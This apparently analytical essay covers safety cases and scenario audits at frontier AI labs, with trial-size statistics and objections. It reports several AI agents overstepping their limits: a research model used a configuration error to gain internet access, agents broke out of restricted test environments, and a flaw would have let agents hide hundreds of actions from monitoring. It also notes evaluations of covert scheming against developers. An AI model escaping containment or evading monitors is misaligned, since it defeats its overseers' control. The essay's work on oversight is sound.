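Since then OpenAI has started to use safety cases like those for oil platforms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as "nascent", so there is little agreement yet on what a good one contains. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full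 safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The procedure has several features of a scenario audit. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, it works as follows:

1. The team writes a safety case covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring.
2. Another person writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
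3. The training team answers the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the affected runs pause.

The dissenter could become the ritual devil's advocate that Betts warned about. OpenAI could reduce that risk by asking for a probability with each objection and scoring dissenters over time to learn whose objections deserve attention. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the procedure covers reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

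Outside evaluators have also begun to test written assumptions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months examining these claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not encourage them to work covertly against their developers.
- Thorough testing does not provoke such behaviour.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
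- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo named the claims before it had results, so it cannot choose them to fit what it finds. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Demand for such documents may grow. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies be required to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). They left open who would enforce this.

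### Whether any of this has changed a decision

OpenAI has changed several decisions, mostly after something had gone wrong. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had not captured. They withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This shows that the company responds to trouble, but also that its testing had been incomplete.

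After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to validate its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Either the August checks missed the error, they did not cover that part of the system, or somebody introduced the error later.

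The episode that followed is the closest thing to a successful audit, because it tested an assumption directly and the flaws it exposed were fixed before work continued. OpenAI paused training again and set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). How many flaws the agents missed is unknown. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

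OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow down releases, and that it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. If a safety case caused that delay, the delay would be evidence that the safety case changed a decision. To show this, OpenAI would have to publish what it had planned before the review and what the review found.

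Anthropic says its decision to delay the early training of new models by six weeks was unrelated to any safety incident, so it might be an example of a developer acting on a doubt before an incident. But a company can have several reasons to wait, including commercial ones, and a delay does not show that the doubt was correct.

### A ladder of evidence

Better evidence could accumulate in five steps, each harder to obtain than the one before.

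1. Dated logs: staff list a plan's assumptions and give each a probability before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Planted faults: someone hides known errors in draft plans to measure how many an audit finds.
3. Random assignment: a lottery decides which plans get an audit.
4. Changed decisions: audited teams alter their plans more often, and for better reasons.
5. Outcomes: audited plans lead to fewer or less serious incidents.

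A log kept by AI companies would record every doubt in the same way, including doubts about assumptions that turned out to be sound, which historians cannot do for Britain's pandemic planning. Each entry needs a date by which somebody will check it and a rule for deciding whether the assumption failed. The assumption also has to be specific enough to test, such as "No agent will reach the internet during this test" rather than "The sandbox is secure."

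Suppose a company logs 200 assumptions and 10 of them fail within a year. If the 20 that staff had doubted most include only one of the 10, staff did no better than chance. Chance would produce four or more only about 1% of the time, so that result would be direct evidence that staff can identify faulty assumptions beforehand, at least in this kind of work. It would not show that an audit caused the good judgement.

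To test the audit itself, someone outside the audit team plants errors in copies of a plan and keeps a sealed list of them. One copy might cite a safeguard that does not exist, like the British plan for SARS. Another might describe two safeguards as independent when both rely on the same service. The auditors report everything that looks wrong, and the organisers count how many planted errors the auditors found and how many sound assumptions they wrongly questioned. The organisers count false alarms because an auditor who objected to every line would find every error. They use copies so that no planted error can reach a live system.

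To test whether audits improve decisions, a manager could write down the intended decision before and after reading an audit. Reviewers who do not know which version came first would judge which is better. This avoids outcome bias because they judge before anyone knows what happened. Managers might still make small changes to look responsive, so the reviewers should also rate how much each change matters.

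### How many plans a trial needs

Suppose ordinary review finds 10% of serious faults and an audit would find 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average, the number of plans needed in each group, with one fault per plan, is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

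With rates of 10% and 20%, the top of the fraction is about 1.99 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs 199 plans. The number of plans needed depends heavily on how much the audit helps.

| Faults found by ordinary review | Faults found with an audit | Plans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 40% | 32 |

No company releases enough models to fill two groups of 199 in a reasonable time. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That is about 3.4 a year, though the company may have had launches he did not work on. At that rate, filling both groups would take 116 years. If five companies took part and each released ten major models a year, it would still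 take eight years, and by then both the models and the audits would have changed.

Counting serious incidents would take far longer. If 2% of releases led to one and audits halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 audited and 2,300 unaudited releases to detect the difference. At 50 releases a year, that would take more than 90 years.

Planted faults make the trial feasible because researchers know where every fault is, so they don't have to wait for one to cause harm, and because one plan can contain several. Results for faults in the same plan are correlated, since the same people review them. With m faults per plan and a correlation of r, the number of faults needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten faults per plan and a correlation of 0.05, each group needs 289 faults, or 29 plans. If the correlation is 0.2, it needs 56 plans. Companies set up tests more often than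 they release models, so one large developer might manage a trial of this size, and several together certainly could.

### Objections

Planted faults may differ from real ones because someone has to think of them, and the most dangerous assumption may be one that nobody in the company can imagine. Finding planted faults would then be weak evidence that auditors can find the ones nobody imagined. Planting faults would also make audits look more effective than they are, because it makes faults more common, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare.

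Researchers can partly measure the size of this problem. Suppose auditors find 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, along with 21 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the plans contain about 30 real faults and the auditors missed nine. If real faults are half as easy to find, the plans contain about 60 and the auditors missed 39. Researchers can roughly tell which case is closer to the truth by recording the real faults that emerge over the next year and checking how many the auditors had listed. They can also copy the planted faults from real incidents and near misses instead of inventing them, as long as the auditors don't recognise the source.

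A second difficulty is secrecy. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold parts of their plans for testing dangerous abilities, because attackers could use the information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and says a full one could take weeks or months. Outside researchers would need deep access to carry one out (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

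Secrecy can also discourage staff from raising the doubts on which an audit depends. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, say that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Wang had helped to lead the safety-case programme. All three have an interest in how people see their dismissal, but a company could measure the effect they describe by comparing how many objections staff put in the assumption log before and after such a dismissal.

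Much of the useful evidence is not sensitive, however. A company could publish the number of assumptions it logged, the share of planted faults its auditors found and the number of decisions it changed without revealing any weaknesses. It could register each audit with an outside body before starting, to guard against publishing only the flattering ones.

The objection that an averted harm leaves no trace is serious for wars and pandemics, but less so for test isolation. Engineers can rebuild the pre-audit version of the plan in a copy with no connection to live systems. They can then have the same AI agents attack both versions, as OpenAI did with its own environments in September. If the agents escape only from the older version, the audit has prevented escapes that engineers can count. This doesn't work for decisions about research spending, because nobody can rerun the year with a different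 budget.

Teams with better monitoring notice more incidents, so audited teams could look worse than the others even on test isolation. Researchers could avoid this by applying the same monitoring system to the stored records of both groups. It would help if developers kept agents' records in a form nobody can alter, as OpenAI has suggested.

Audits also take time from people who have other safety work. If one occupies four people for a week, auditing 29 plans would take 116 person-weeks, or about two and a half years of one person's work. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the same few specialists may be needed to watch the tests. After July, OpenAI had to prioritize its safety work. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused (OpenAI). Delay also has a commercial cost, and the executives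 who received the employees' emails clearly thought it mattered.

### Auditing before proof exists

A modest chance of preventing a large loss can justify a small expense, so a company can reasonably try an audit before there is proof that audits work. Suppose an audit costs $200,000, the plan has a 2% chance of leading to a serious incident, and the audit would prevent one incident in ten. The audit then lowers the chance of an incident by 0.2 percentage points, and is worthwhile if an incident would cost more than $100 million. If it would prevent only one in fifty, the threshold is $500 million. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of prevention. The costs of an incident also include more than repairs. For example, since July, OpenAI has paused training more than once and told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

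The argument is strongest for checks like the one somebody could have made on 6 July, when the assumption had already failed, the next test was about to start, and the question would have taken an afternoon to answer. It is much weaker for a long review of every belief behind a research budget, which would use more staff time and might find nothing anyone could act on.

Organizations could adopt scenario audits without making better decisions. American intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques long before controlled trials of the best-known one found no gain in accuracy. An audit that adds nothing can also do harm if managers treat a completed form as evidence of safety, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft suggests.

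AI companies can avoid this by measuring from the start how well audits work. They cannot audit every plan at once, so they should audit the riskiest first and could choose the order of the rest by lottery. A company with 60 ordinary test set-ups could plant faults in copies of all of them, audit 30 in the first three months and audit the other 30 in the next three. Every set-up would be audited, and the first three months would provide a randomised comparison with ordinary review for almost no extra work. If audits found no more planted faults than ordinary review did, the company would have good reason to change the method or spend the time on something else.
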